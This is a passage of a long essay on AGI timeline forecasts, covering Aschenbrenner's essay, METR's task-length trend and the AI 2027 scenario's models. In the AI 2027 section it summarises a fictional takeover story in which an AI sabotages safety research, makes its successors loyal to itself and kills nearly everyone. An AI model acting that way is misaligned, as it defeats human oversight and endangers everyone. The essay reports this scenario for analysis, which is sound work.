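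The agreement did not stop anyone from naming a year for AGI, but confidentiality kept former staff from backing up a date with details of unreleased models. Listeners therefore faced the same problem as with the secret reasons of 2017. The ban on criticism could also hide evidence for later dates, because a former employee who thought OpenAI was exaggerating its progress would have broken the agreement by saying so.

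### "Situational Awareness"

According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, Aschenbrenner says OpenAI fired him for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak. On 4 June 2024, Aschenbrenner (2024) released *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay giving his reasons for predicting AGI by 2027. Fortune (2025) compares it to the "Long Telegram", in which the diplomat George Kennan warned American leaders about the Soviet threat.

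Aschenbrenner made his calculation in the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*. He measured progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of "effective compute", which combines the computation used in training with savings from better algorithms. Training with ten times as much computation counts as one OOM, and so does an algorithm that gets the same result from a tenth of the computation. He estimated that added computation and better algorithms were each contributing about 0.5 OOMs a year, roughly a tripling.

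| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2 OOMs very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithms | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Total effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | From raw text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to remote worker |

"Unhobbling" means removing limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has. For example, early language models had to answer mathematics problems immediately, without working through them. Letting them write out their steps improved their answers as much as a tenfold increase in computation would have. On a set of METR's tasks, the GPT-4 base model succeeded 5% of the time and the released version 20%. Better training and tools later raised this to nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner thought such gains were about as important as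 the extra computation, but he left them out of the total because he could not put them on the same scale.

He then compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, and argued that another jump of the same size should produce something like an expert with a PhD. He used "AGI" to mean AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He called its arrival by 2027 "strikingly plausible" at the start of the chapter, but by the end he wrote "We are on course for AGI by 2027".

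His best guess of 5 orders of magnitude is a little generous. Growth of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year from each of the two sources adds up to 4 over four years, a 10,000-fold increase, which is less than the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Reaching 5 requires either the larger of his two figures for computation, which would take a cluster costing $100 billion or more, or the extra nine months from March 2027, four years after GPT-4's release, to the end of that year.

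The comparison with children is a bigger weakness, as Aschenbrenner partly acknowledged. A high-schooler who could pass GPT-4's exams could also remember last week and use a computer, which GPT-4 could not do without help. He attributed these failures to hobbling, so his predicted date depends heavily on removing it, the one source of progress he could not measure.

He also worried that AI companies would run out of text to train on. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the largest public collection of web pages had only about 30 trillion left after a simple clean-up. He thought there was "a very real chance" that progress would stall, but guessed that the companies would find a way around the shortage.

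In an addendum, he explained why he had stopped spreading his probability evenly over many decades. He was uncertain about how many OOMs AGI would take, and the industry was getting through OOMs unusually fast. If someone gives an 80% chance that AGI needs at most ten OOMs beyond GPT-4, spread evenly across the ten, each OOM adds 8 percentage points. At five OOMs every four years, the chance that AGI has arrived grows by 10 points a year. If money and easy improvements then run short and progress slows to a quarter of that speed, it grows by only 2.5 points a year. He concluded that the most likely year for AGI was in the late 2020s, even for people whose medians were much later.

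Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner's forecast rested on assumptions that needed much closer scrutiny. Public data up to June 2025 mostly matched Aschenbrenner's estimates of computation and algorithms, but people who doubted AGI by 2027 could accept those estimates and still reject the last step of his argument.

### Reasoning models and Altman's claim

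One part of the essay looked right within months. Aschenbrenner had written that GPT-4 could make good use of only a few hundred tokens of thought, about what a person thinks in a few minutes, while millions of tokens would correspond to months of work. In the board game Hex, researchers had found that 1.2 orders of magnitude more thinking could replace about one order of magnitude of training. If language models were similar, four more orders of magnitude of thinking would be worth about three of training, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

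In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first of its "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. In December it announced o3 and claimed the model could solve 25% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems that earlier models almost always failed. The careers charity 80,000 Hours (2026) credits the two models with starting a wave of short timelines inside the companies and among the public.

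The next month Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, claimed in *Reflections* that the company was now confident it could build AGI as it had long defined the term. According to TIME, that definition was a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Altman gave no date for AGI and wrote only that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025. His earlier estimate for superintelligence, "thousands of days", could mean anything from five and a half years to nearly 25. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more specific and put AGI three to five years away.

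Outside tests of the new models gave mixed results. In March 2025, mathematicians tested several of them, including o1-pro and o3-mini, on the problems from that week's USA Math Olympiad, and none scored above 5%. Four months later, AI reached gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the March scores were not proof that AI could not do real mathematics.

### How the signals travelled

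Aschenbrenner's essay quickly reached people outside the forums. On 30 September 2024 he discussed it with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson at a seminar advertised in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), and the organisers used his summary of the argument as the abstract. Other insiders gave their views on podcasts. Aschenbrenner quoted a podcast remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who guessed that a shortage of data would not hold AI back.

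The essay also drew on private talk. He wrote that the "SF-rumor-mill" was full of stories about huge chip orders, and he mentioned a rumour that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion cluster. Readers in other cities could not check where such a rumour started, or whether several people repeating it had all heard it from one source.

The insiders also knew one another. Aschenbrenner opened his chapter with a remark by Sutskever from about 2015, which he had got from Amodei: "The models, they just want to learn." Sutskever later led the team that Aschenbrenner joined, and OpenAI listed Aschenbrenner as a contributor to the 2023 superalignment announcement. The announcement, Amodei's interviews and *Situational Awareness* therefore drew on some of the same evidence and conversations, and were not three independent opinions.

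People from the companies, safety organisations and the press also meet at the same events. The newsletter Understanding AI described a Berkeley conference called The Curve, where many attendees were "AGI-pilled", slang for convinced that AGI is coming. Newcomers to such events can easily adopt other attendees' predicted dates for AGI, along with their confidence in them.

### How much an insider's word is worth

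The best reason to listen to insiders is that they have information nobody else has. By 2024 the leading companies had stopped publishing how much their algorithms were improving, and OpenAI staff knew about reasoning models before the public did. Insiders' technical skill is a weaker reason. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, who write sceptically about AI, argue that university researchers are just as skilled.

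But insiders don't always share bad news. Narayanan and colleagues describe how, in late 2024, three news organisations revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. A month earlier, the industry had generally expected that making models bigger would keep working for the foreseeable future. People at the companies must have learned of the problems first, yet the public heard about them from reporters.

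Many insiders also gain if others believe them. Altman wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI had not foreseen needing "such a crazy amount of capital", and investors are more willing to supply it if they think AGI is near. Aschenbrenner had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, backed by Patrick and John Collison, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. *Every* described the firm as an extra motive for him to attract attention. *Fortune* put the size of the resulting hedge fund at $1.5 billion in 2025.

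Money cannot explain everyone's view. Kokotajlo was prepared to give up most of his family's wealth to speak freely, and after leaving OpenAI he still predicted that AGI would arrive soon. He was sincere, but he was not an expert chosen at random. Altman recalled that OpenAI's founders started the company because they believed AGI was possible, at a time when very few people cared. Anyone who chose to work there probably shared some of that belief, so former employees are a self-selected group too.

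Insiders also disagree. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had access to unreleased models and remained unconvinced that language models would lead to human-level AI. If the companies' private evidence had settled the question, someone in his position should have found it hard to dismiss. LeCun has made mistakes, though. In 2022 he said that even "GPT-5000" would not be able to reason about physical interactions, and Aschenbrenner says that GPT-4 did so easily a year later.

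What insiders say is most useful when it concerns the next model, which they may already have tried. They have much less of an advantage in predicting what will happen in three years, because that depends on research nobody has done yet. Private information can also lead insiders to expect later dates. A senior employee at one AI company told *80,000 Hours* that his timelines had lengthened during 2025 because training on mathematics and code had not carried over to messier tasks as he had hoped.

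### Did Amodei's date keep receding?

Critics have accused Amodei of always saying that AGI is two or three years away. One compared him to Elon Musk, who has promised fully self-driving cars within about a year almost every year since 2015.

| Date | Milestone | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast | AI that seems like "a generally well educated human" in an hour's conversation | "could happen in two or three years" |
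| February 2025, Amodei | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | "Possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)" |
| March 2025, Anthropic's website | AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | "we expect" it "in late 2026 or early 2027" |
| March 2025, Anthropic's submission to the US government | The same | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" |

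The 2023 forecast ran from August 2025 to August 2026, with a midpoint of February 2026. The forecast on Anthropic's website was centred on about New Year 2027. It came 19 months after the first, but its central date was about 11 months later, so the forecast wait had shrunk by about eight months.

The milestone had also become harder, since seeming well educated for an hour is much easier than doing the research of a Nobel laureate. One critic replied that "well educated" and "highly intelligent" describe much the same person and that Amodei had never explained the difference. But because the tasks differ so much, the two statements, made 19 months apart, could both be right, and they do not show him postponing a single prediction.

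His vagueness about probability is a fairer complaint. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* identifies Anthropic as the only AI company with an official forecast for AGI. It also notes that "we expect" suggests a probability above 50%, while "could" might mean only something above 25%. A forecaster who uses both can claim success if the event happens and point to the weaker wording if it doesn't. In November 2025, before the new models of 2026, the post's author expected events to have clearly refuted the forecast by mid-2027.

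### When "long" became short

Insiders gave some of the earliest dates for AGI, but an April review of forecasts from five groups of experts found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years (Todd, 2025). Todd thought each group had different weaknesses and that AGI before 2030 was within the range of expert opinion, although many experts disagreed.

That month Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that, as a result, people who expected human-level AI in the 2030s now counted as sceptics. She recalled that in 2016 one writer had needed 8,500 words to argue for a better than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036.

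People with short timelines used to argue that safety research, international agreements and better security at AI companies could take decades, so work should start immediately. If the sceptics now expect advanced AI in the 2030s, their own forecasts also support starting immediately. That spring, another forecaster put his median for the full automation of remote work about 20 years away. Most people would have called this aggressive, but in AI circles he had to defend it as the cautious view.

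## March 2025: METR's task-length trend becomes a common reference point

Insiders' forecasts depended largely on models and conversations that outsiders could not examine. In March 2025, METR published a measurement that anyone could extrapolate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reported that the length of software tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. People who disagreed about timelines soon argued about this trend much as they had once argued about Cotra's biological anchors.

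It was hard to forecast dates from older benchmarks. GPT-4 did well on MMLU, but nobody could work out from its score when AI would be able to run a research project. Once models scored close to 100%, the test was no use for tracking further progress. METR instead ranked tasks by how long they take a skilled person. This scale has no upper limit, and people can compare it with their own work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

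METR began with 170 tasks. The shortest 66, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person between one and 30 seconds. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven machine-learning problems take eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

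METR then timed people doing the tasks. It recruited professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average, and recorded more than 800 attempts lasting 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks, METR's researchers estimated the length themselves.

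Next, METR gave each AI model about eight attempts at every task and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. It fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and σ(0) is 50%, so h is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

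Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon one-fifth as long, a typical gap in the study. Its curve gives it an 80% chance of success on a 12-minute task, a 50% chance on a one-hour task and, because the curve is symmetrical, a 20% chance on a five-hour task. These task lengths are how long the work takes people, not the AI. On tasks it completes, AI is usually several times faster than people, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page for new results.

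Finally, METR plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line to the points. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. On the fitted line, the horizon doubles every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR is more confident in the slope than in any single horizon. If its tasks happened to be unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long by a similar factor, which would raise the whole line without making it steeper.

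### From a line to a date

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line to a horizon of one month, which they counted as 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because new employees often take about that long to learn their jobs and start being useful. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% confidence interval about two years wide. The interval doesn't account for the trend changing or the tasks being a poor guide to real work, which they considered the larger sources of uncertainty.

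*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), which revised METR's earlier measurements, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, a horizon of 60 minutes. By the same calculation, reaching 167 hours from there would take about 7.4 doublings (log₂ 167). At 207 days per doubling, that is about 1,530 days, which leads to spring 2029. But the horizon doubled faster than that in the revised series, every 131 days among models released since 2023 and every 89 days among those released since 2024.

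| Task length at 50% success | Doublings from one hour | 207 days each | 131 days each | 89 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 5.3 | March 2028 | January 2027 | June 2026 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 7.4 | May 2029 | October 2027 | December 2026 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 11.0 | May 2031 | January 2029 | October 2027 |

The projected date for month-long tasks moves by almost two and a half years depending on which models are used to fit the trend. The years since 2024 deserve more weight if reasoning models changed how AI improves. But these models may have brought only a temporary burst, since companies can multiply their spending on a new training method only while it is a small part of the budget. In that case, the longer record is a better guide. Kwa and colleagues also had only seven models from 2024 and 2025, and said they had low confidence in a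 line fitted to those alone.

The target is just as uncertain, because nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to do most cognitive work. Requiring a horizon of a year instead of a month adds two years to the forecast at the slowest pace in the table. The 80% horizons in the paper were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, so requiring 80% success adds 14 to 18 months at the slowest pace and six to eight months at the fastest.

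Even large errors in the measured horizons would move the forecast dates relatively little. If every horizon were ten times too long, the dates would slip by 3.3 doublings, which is less than two years if each doubling takes 207 days and about ten months if it takes 89. People who accept a steep exponential trend therefore have little reason to change their minds because the measurements are rough, and much more reason to worry about whether the doublings will continue.

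### The series runs past its longest tasks

The table below gives some of the main points on METR's graph. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported the figures from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, except the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 (full version) | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
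| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

By the end of 2025, METR had too few tasks that the best models failed. Its January 2026 revision of the task set raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed humans on only five of them. Most of the new time-horizon estimates were within the old margins of error, although some moved noticeably. GPT-5's horizon had been 2 hours 17 minutes on the old set of tasks.

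Claude Opus 4.6 appeared a few days after the revision and solved some of the hardest tasks in the new set. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 hours to 66. That range covers 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the acceleration that winter was real or a statistical artefact. METR (2026) called its set of tasks "nearly saturated" in a progress report for February.

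On 3 March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had made some recent horizons up to 20% too long. The correction hardly affected the extrapolation, since a 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling. The lack of long tasks was a bigger problem. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The model's result of "at least 16 hours" was consistent with both steady growth since Opus 4.6 and a sudden jump.

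On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covered public models and skills that matter for automating AI research. METR had added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

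If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon at that pace reaches a working month in about April 2027, between the dates in the two faster columns of the extrapolation table. But the human times for the longest tasks are estimates, so "a week" depends partly on someone's judgement of how long a person would need.

### Criticisms and METR's answers

A common complaint is that succeeding half the time is a low bar. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, pointed out that a graph of 50% success does not measure reliability, which he considers the main weakness of generative AI. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he added that Mythos had "broken" the graph only at the 50% level, because METR's tasks were still hard enough to test whether models could succeed 80% or 95% of the time.

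METR answers that its 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate as its 50% horizons, doubling every 204 days in the original paper. It says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects a similar trend at higher success rates.

Individual models have not always followed this pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A few months later, Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours.

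The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks, so a model may do some of them reliably and others not at all. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could tell in advance which tasks the model would always complete could rely on it for those.

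The criticism that METR's tasks are too tidy is harder to answer. Computers score them, and few penalize mistakes, limit resources or involve other agents. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, acknowledged that METR had been open about this but argued that the results reveal almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Real projects often have vague or shifting goals, and colleagues can disagree about whether the finished work is good.

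Kwa and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they had improved at a similar rate on both. This is decent evidence against an immediate plateau. However, even the messiest tasks in the comparison were scored automatically, so the result may not carry over to work that only a person can judge. When METR later assessed the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests, it found that AI performed substantially worse.

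METR tested models on some tasks requiring judgement in its November 2026 study. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is often sceptical of claims about AI, welcomed METR's new tests and was not surprised by the results. On the day METR released the study, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures from inside OpenAI and Google also imply much shorter horizons on real research tasks.

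The original graph covered only software and research tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons in other areas, including self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface, although many of these data were less robust. The trends were similarly exponential but had very different starting points, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If AI's horizon in some job is 100 times shorter than in software, it is 6.6 doublings behind. That would delay automation of the job by nearly four years if horizons double every 207 days, or by about a year and a half if they double every 89. A forecaster predicting when AI will be able to do most cognitive work has to add this lag, but may not need to if they expect AI to automate AI research first.

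Witkin also criticised the human timings, saying they came from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR had 558 human attempts at its longer tasks but used only the 286 successful ones to set the times. Leaving out people who gave up could make a difficult task look shorter than it is.

METR thinks its estimates of how long tasks take humans are more likely to be too long than too short, because the people it hired were unfamiliar with the projects. In a test on repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. At that ratio, a one-hour horizon based on contractors' times would be 3 to 12 minutes if based on the maintainers' times. AI is therefore much closer to replacing a new freelancer than an employee who has worked on the same code for years.

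Marcus had raised a more basic objection in 2025 in *The latest AI scaling graph*, an essay that drew on work with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. He praised METR's care in building the tasks but thought it odd to measure their difficulty for AI by how long they take a person. Some things that people do in seconds have been very hard for computers. The measure worked fairly well within METR's set of tasks, where the logarithm of human time accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in the models' average success rates. But those were software tasks, and human time may not predict AI's success in other kinds of work.

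### Did AI make real developers faster?

METR tested AI on everyday programming in a randomised trial published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

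This result is compatible with a graph on which the best models of early 2025 could do an hour's work, because the hour is in contractors' time. The developers in the trial were more like METR's maintainers, who would do the same work in a few minutes, and the jobs in the trial took about two hours on average. Someone who knows a project that well may spend longer explaining a job to the AI and correcting its answer than doing the job alone.

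METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. This time it estimated that AI cut the time needed by 18% for developers who had been in the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, although both margins of error included no change. METR did not trust these estimates and thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some developers had refused to take part when they might have to work without AI, and others had held back the tasks for which they most wanted it.

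Within a year, AI was probably speeding developers up, so it would be a mistake to cite the 19% slowdown as a fact about current AI. But the developers also misjudged their own speed. When people inside AI companies say AI has made them much faster, their impression is therefore weak evidence unless somebody has measured the work.

### How the graph moved opinion

METR's announcement spread widely on social media in March 2025, and the graph soon appeared in the Financial Times. A month later METR added o3, which was above the earlier trend, and the idea that progress was accelerating also spread. Marcus complained that METR's blog and tweets had left out the paper's careful qualifications, and that other people then exaggerated further. He quoted a prediction that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks longer than an hour.

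Witkin thought the graph deserved much less attention, but he collected evidence of its influence. The AI Futures Project called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, described it as "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". In The Indian Express article *How do you measure an AI boom?*, Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani said that METR's measurements had "escaped containment from the Silicon Valley AI community". The article also reports that investors study the graph and that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the longest horizon.

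Cotra revised her forecasts for 2026 because of a new point on METR's graph. On 14 January, when the record was about five hours, she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. Seven weeks later, after METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. She had joined METR by then and did not take the estimate literally, but she thought it was strong enough evidence to change her mind. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 40 hours, progress has been close to the fast end of her January range.

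The reaction to Mythos in May was less careful. Marcus described a wave of panic on Twitter over a measurement that METR had labelled unreliable. Even Peter Wildeford, whom Marcus considers a sober forecaster, worried that the model had "broken" the graph. Marcus answered that Mythos was close to the existing trend on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. He was right that running out of hard tasks doesn't show a leap in ability. But this didn't do much to reassure people who already thought the existing trend led to very capable AI within a few years.

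METR publishes its analysis code and data, so people can refit the line themselves instead of relying on METR for the slope. They still have to trust its choice of tasks and its figures for how long those tasks take humans. Everyone who shortens their timelines because of the graph is relying on the same set of measurements, so a flaw in it would mislead them all in the same direction.

Some people already expected AGI soon before the graph existed, so it cannot explain their views. Kokotajlo has said that his short timelines predated the graph and that he was slightly relieved when he saw it. His relief makes sense, since his median for AGI in spring 2025 was 2028, while the seven-month doubling trend in METR's original paper did not reach even month-long software tasks, at 50% success, until 2029.

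## April 2025: the AI 2027 scenario, its model and its critics

A few weeks after METR published its trend, the AI Futures Project used it in a forecast that made 2027 one of the most likely years for AI to take over coding. Most people came across the forecast through a story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which imagines how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, might develop superintelligence. It has one ending in which nearly everyone dies and another in which people narrowly keep control.

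Kokotajlo led the project. His co-authors were Lifland, Alexander, Thomas Larsen (a former MIRI researcher) and Romeo Dean (a Harvard student who worked on the computing and security forecasts). The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies, and got comments from more than 100 people. Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

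### What happens in the story

In the scenario, AI agents in 2025 can order a burrito but often get it wrong. By early 2026, OpenBrain's models speed up its work on algorithms by 50%. In early 2027 they can do nearly all of its coding, and China steals the best model. Each generation of AI then helps to build a better one, and within about a year OpenBrain has superintelligence.

OpenBrain's staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and someone leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to slow down, with China only months behind. In one ending, the committee decides to keep racing. The AI makes its successors loyal to itself, fills the world with robot factories and, in 2030, kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, OpenBrain switches to a safer design and keeps control of its AI, although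 a small group ends up with enormous power.

In episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Lifland said the team added the hopeful ending partly so that readers wouldn't overestimate how certain it was of disaster. The team had also tried to write an ending in which people had plenty of time to make AI safe, but couldn't come up with international politics that seemed realistic.

### Where the year came from

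Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, a year before METR's graph existed. The scenario's year, 2027, was roughly Kokotajlo's median for AGI at the time. Kokotajlo thought AI was already good at most things except long projects, which require noticing mistakes and changing plans. He thought companies had hardly begun to train AI for such projects. He also couldn't find a benchmark that seemed likely to last beyond 2027 without AI reaching the top score.

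According to Lifland, Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 before publication largely because of the group's new model. The team kept the story's dates because changing them would have taken a lot of work and 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year. The date in the title therefore did not come from the model. Lifland told AXRP that the timelines forecast served mainly to explain the team's reasoning.

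*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". With such a system, the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. Three forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

| Median date for a superhuman coder | Time horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps | After allowing for other factors (80% interval) |
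|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| FutureSearch | – | 2032 | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

FutureSearch explained in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that it had added about a year for possibilities outside the model, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan or AI companies prioritizing something other than coding.

With Lifland's inputs, the time-horizon model gave 2026 as the most likely year and August 2027 as the median. The benchmarks-and-gaps model gave 2027 and December 2028. The story's year therefore reasonably reflected the team's most likely years, but not their medians. In November 2025, the authors added a note to the scenario's front page about the difference between their most likely year and their medians.

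### Extending the time horizon

The simpler model starts from METR's measurement of the tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, and estimates when they will be long enough for a superhuman coder. Its main inputs were:

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 80% time horizon required | 10 working years | 1.5 working months |
| Time for the next doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
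| Chance that doublings keep taking equally long | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that each takes 10% more time than the last | 10% | 10% |
| Allowance for making the AI cheap and fast enough | 4 months | 4 months |
| Companies' lead over what they have released | 1.2 months | 1.2 months |

The model drew most of these values at random from wide ranges and ran the calculation thousands of times. Lifland's range for the required horizon went from one month to 1,200 years. He set the range so high because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people METR timed were not the best in the world.

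The 10% option has a large effect. Suppose the first doubling takes 6 months. The next takes 5.4 months, the one after that 4.86, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is:

6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 60 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n increases, 0.9ⁿ falls towards zero and the total approaches 60 months without passing it. Any number of doublings fits into five years, so the horizon becomes infinite at the five-year mark.

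| Doublings | Horizon, starting from 15 minutes | Time at 6 months each | Time if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 2.5 years | 2.0 years |
| 10 | 6 working weeks | 5 years | 3.3 years |
| 20 | 131 working years | 10 years | 4.4 years |
| 40 | 137 million working years | 20 years | 4.9 years |
| Unlimited | Infinite | Never | 5 years |

The limit is the first doubling time divided by the rate of shrinkage. With the model's first doubling time of 4.5 months, the limit is 45 months, a period that ends in December 2028.

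This helps explain how Lifland and Jurkovic could both arrive at 2027 although Lifland required a horizon about 80 times as long as Jurkovic did. Using the middle value of each input, the horizon reaches Jurkovic's target in 29 months and Lifland's in 37 if each doubling takes less time than the last, compared with 45 and 73 months if every doubling takes the same time.

Both models then move the date earlier because AI helps with AI research. They measure progress in "2024-months", the amount the field achieved in a month at its 2024 pace. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic guessed 5.5. Algorithms account for half of progress in the model, and the other half, computing power, does not speed up. With Lifland's figure, each calendar month would contain (8.5 + 1) ÷ 2, or 4.75, 2024-months. The pace rises gradually towards that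 level as AI improves.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland trusted the other model more. It starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems from METR that gives people and AI systems open-ended scores. The best AI at the time scored about 0.6. The forecasters estimated when AI would reach 1.5, which they thought was about what the best person could score in eight hours. They then listed what an AI scoring 1.5 would still lack and guessed how long each improvement would take at the 2024 pace of progress.

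| What the AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects | 18 months | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working from vague instructions, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The exact work AI companies do | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Doing all this cheaply and quickly | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
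| Anything they had not thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The forecasters disagreed most about vague instructions. Lifland thought an AI able to finish a month-long project would already have most of the skills needed to manage without tests. But he admitted that progress on easily scored tasks had repeatedly surprised him, while the effects on real work had been smaller than he expected.

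*Comments on AI 2027* argued that this way of forecasting has a bad record, because people keep discovering new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. A reply said that earlier benchmarks had usually been much more obviously far from AGI, but accepted the warning, since people had once thought that playing chess well would require general intelligence. The table does add time for unknown gaps, a little over five months in Lifland's estimate and more than a year in FutureSearch's, but neither estimate had much evidence behind it.

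### titotal's critique

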